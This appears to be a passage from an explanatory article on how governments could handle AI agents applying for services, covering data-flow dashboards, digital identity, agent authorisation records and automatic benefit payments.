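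Once AI agents can deal with several public agencies for a user, the user will need to see where their information has gone. Ad Hoc mocked up a screen for a food truck permit that involves a city clerk, a fire department and two state agencies. It shows the owner that only the tax department receives the truck's revenue estimates. It also shows which official is responsible for each completed or current step and how to contact them. If the permit is delayed, the owner can call the health inspector instead of asking the AI agent what went wrong.

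A secure digital identity would help with several of these problems. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies. If a state can confirm that a claim comes from Ruth, it can fill in details it already holds and limit each person to a reasonable number of claims. That would make it much harder for one person to send 300 claims under false names. A digital identity wouldn't shorten a 4,000-page letter, though, and a strict limit could block someone who has two genuine disputes in the same month. People without the right documents or a smartphone would also need another way to apply.

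Proof of identity doesn't show what Ruth has allowed her agent to do. The state could let her record that separately, by naming the agent, the task and an end date. She could cancel the permission on the state's website, even if the company behind the agent had stopped answering her emails.

The most thorough redesign would remove the application. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from TNO, a Dutch research institute that worked with Schmitz, notes that governments can sometimes pay benefits automatically to people who qualify. Nobody needs an agent to claim such a benefit, and the office has no letters to read. Automatic payment also reaches people like Walter, who would otherwise not open the form.

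Automatic payment requires accurate records and enough money to pay everyone who is eligible. If the records are wrong, the state may refuse thousands of people who never applied and don't know they can object. It should write to those it turns down as well as those it pays, and show them the figures it used. The state could get Ruth's wage figures from her new employer's payroll reports, but it would still have to ask about her cash tips. Her renewal could then be a single question, which she could answer on her phone during a break.
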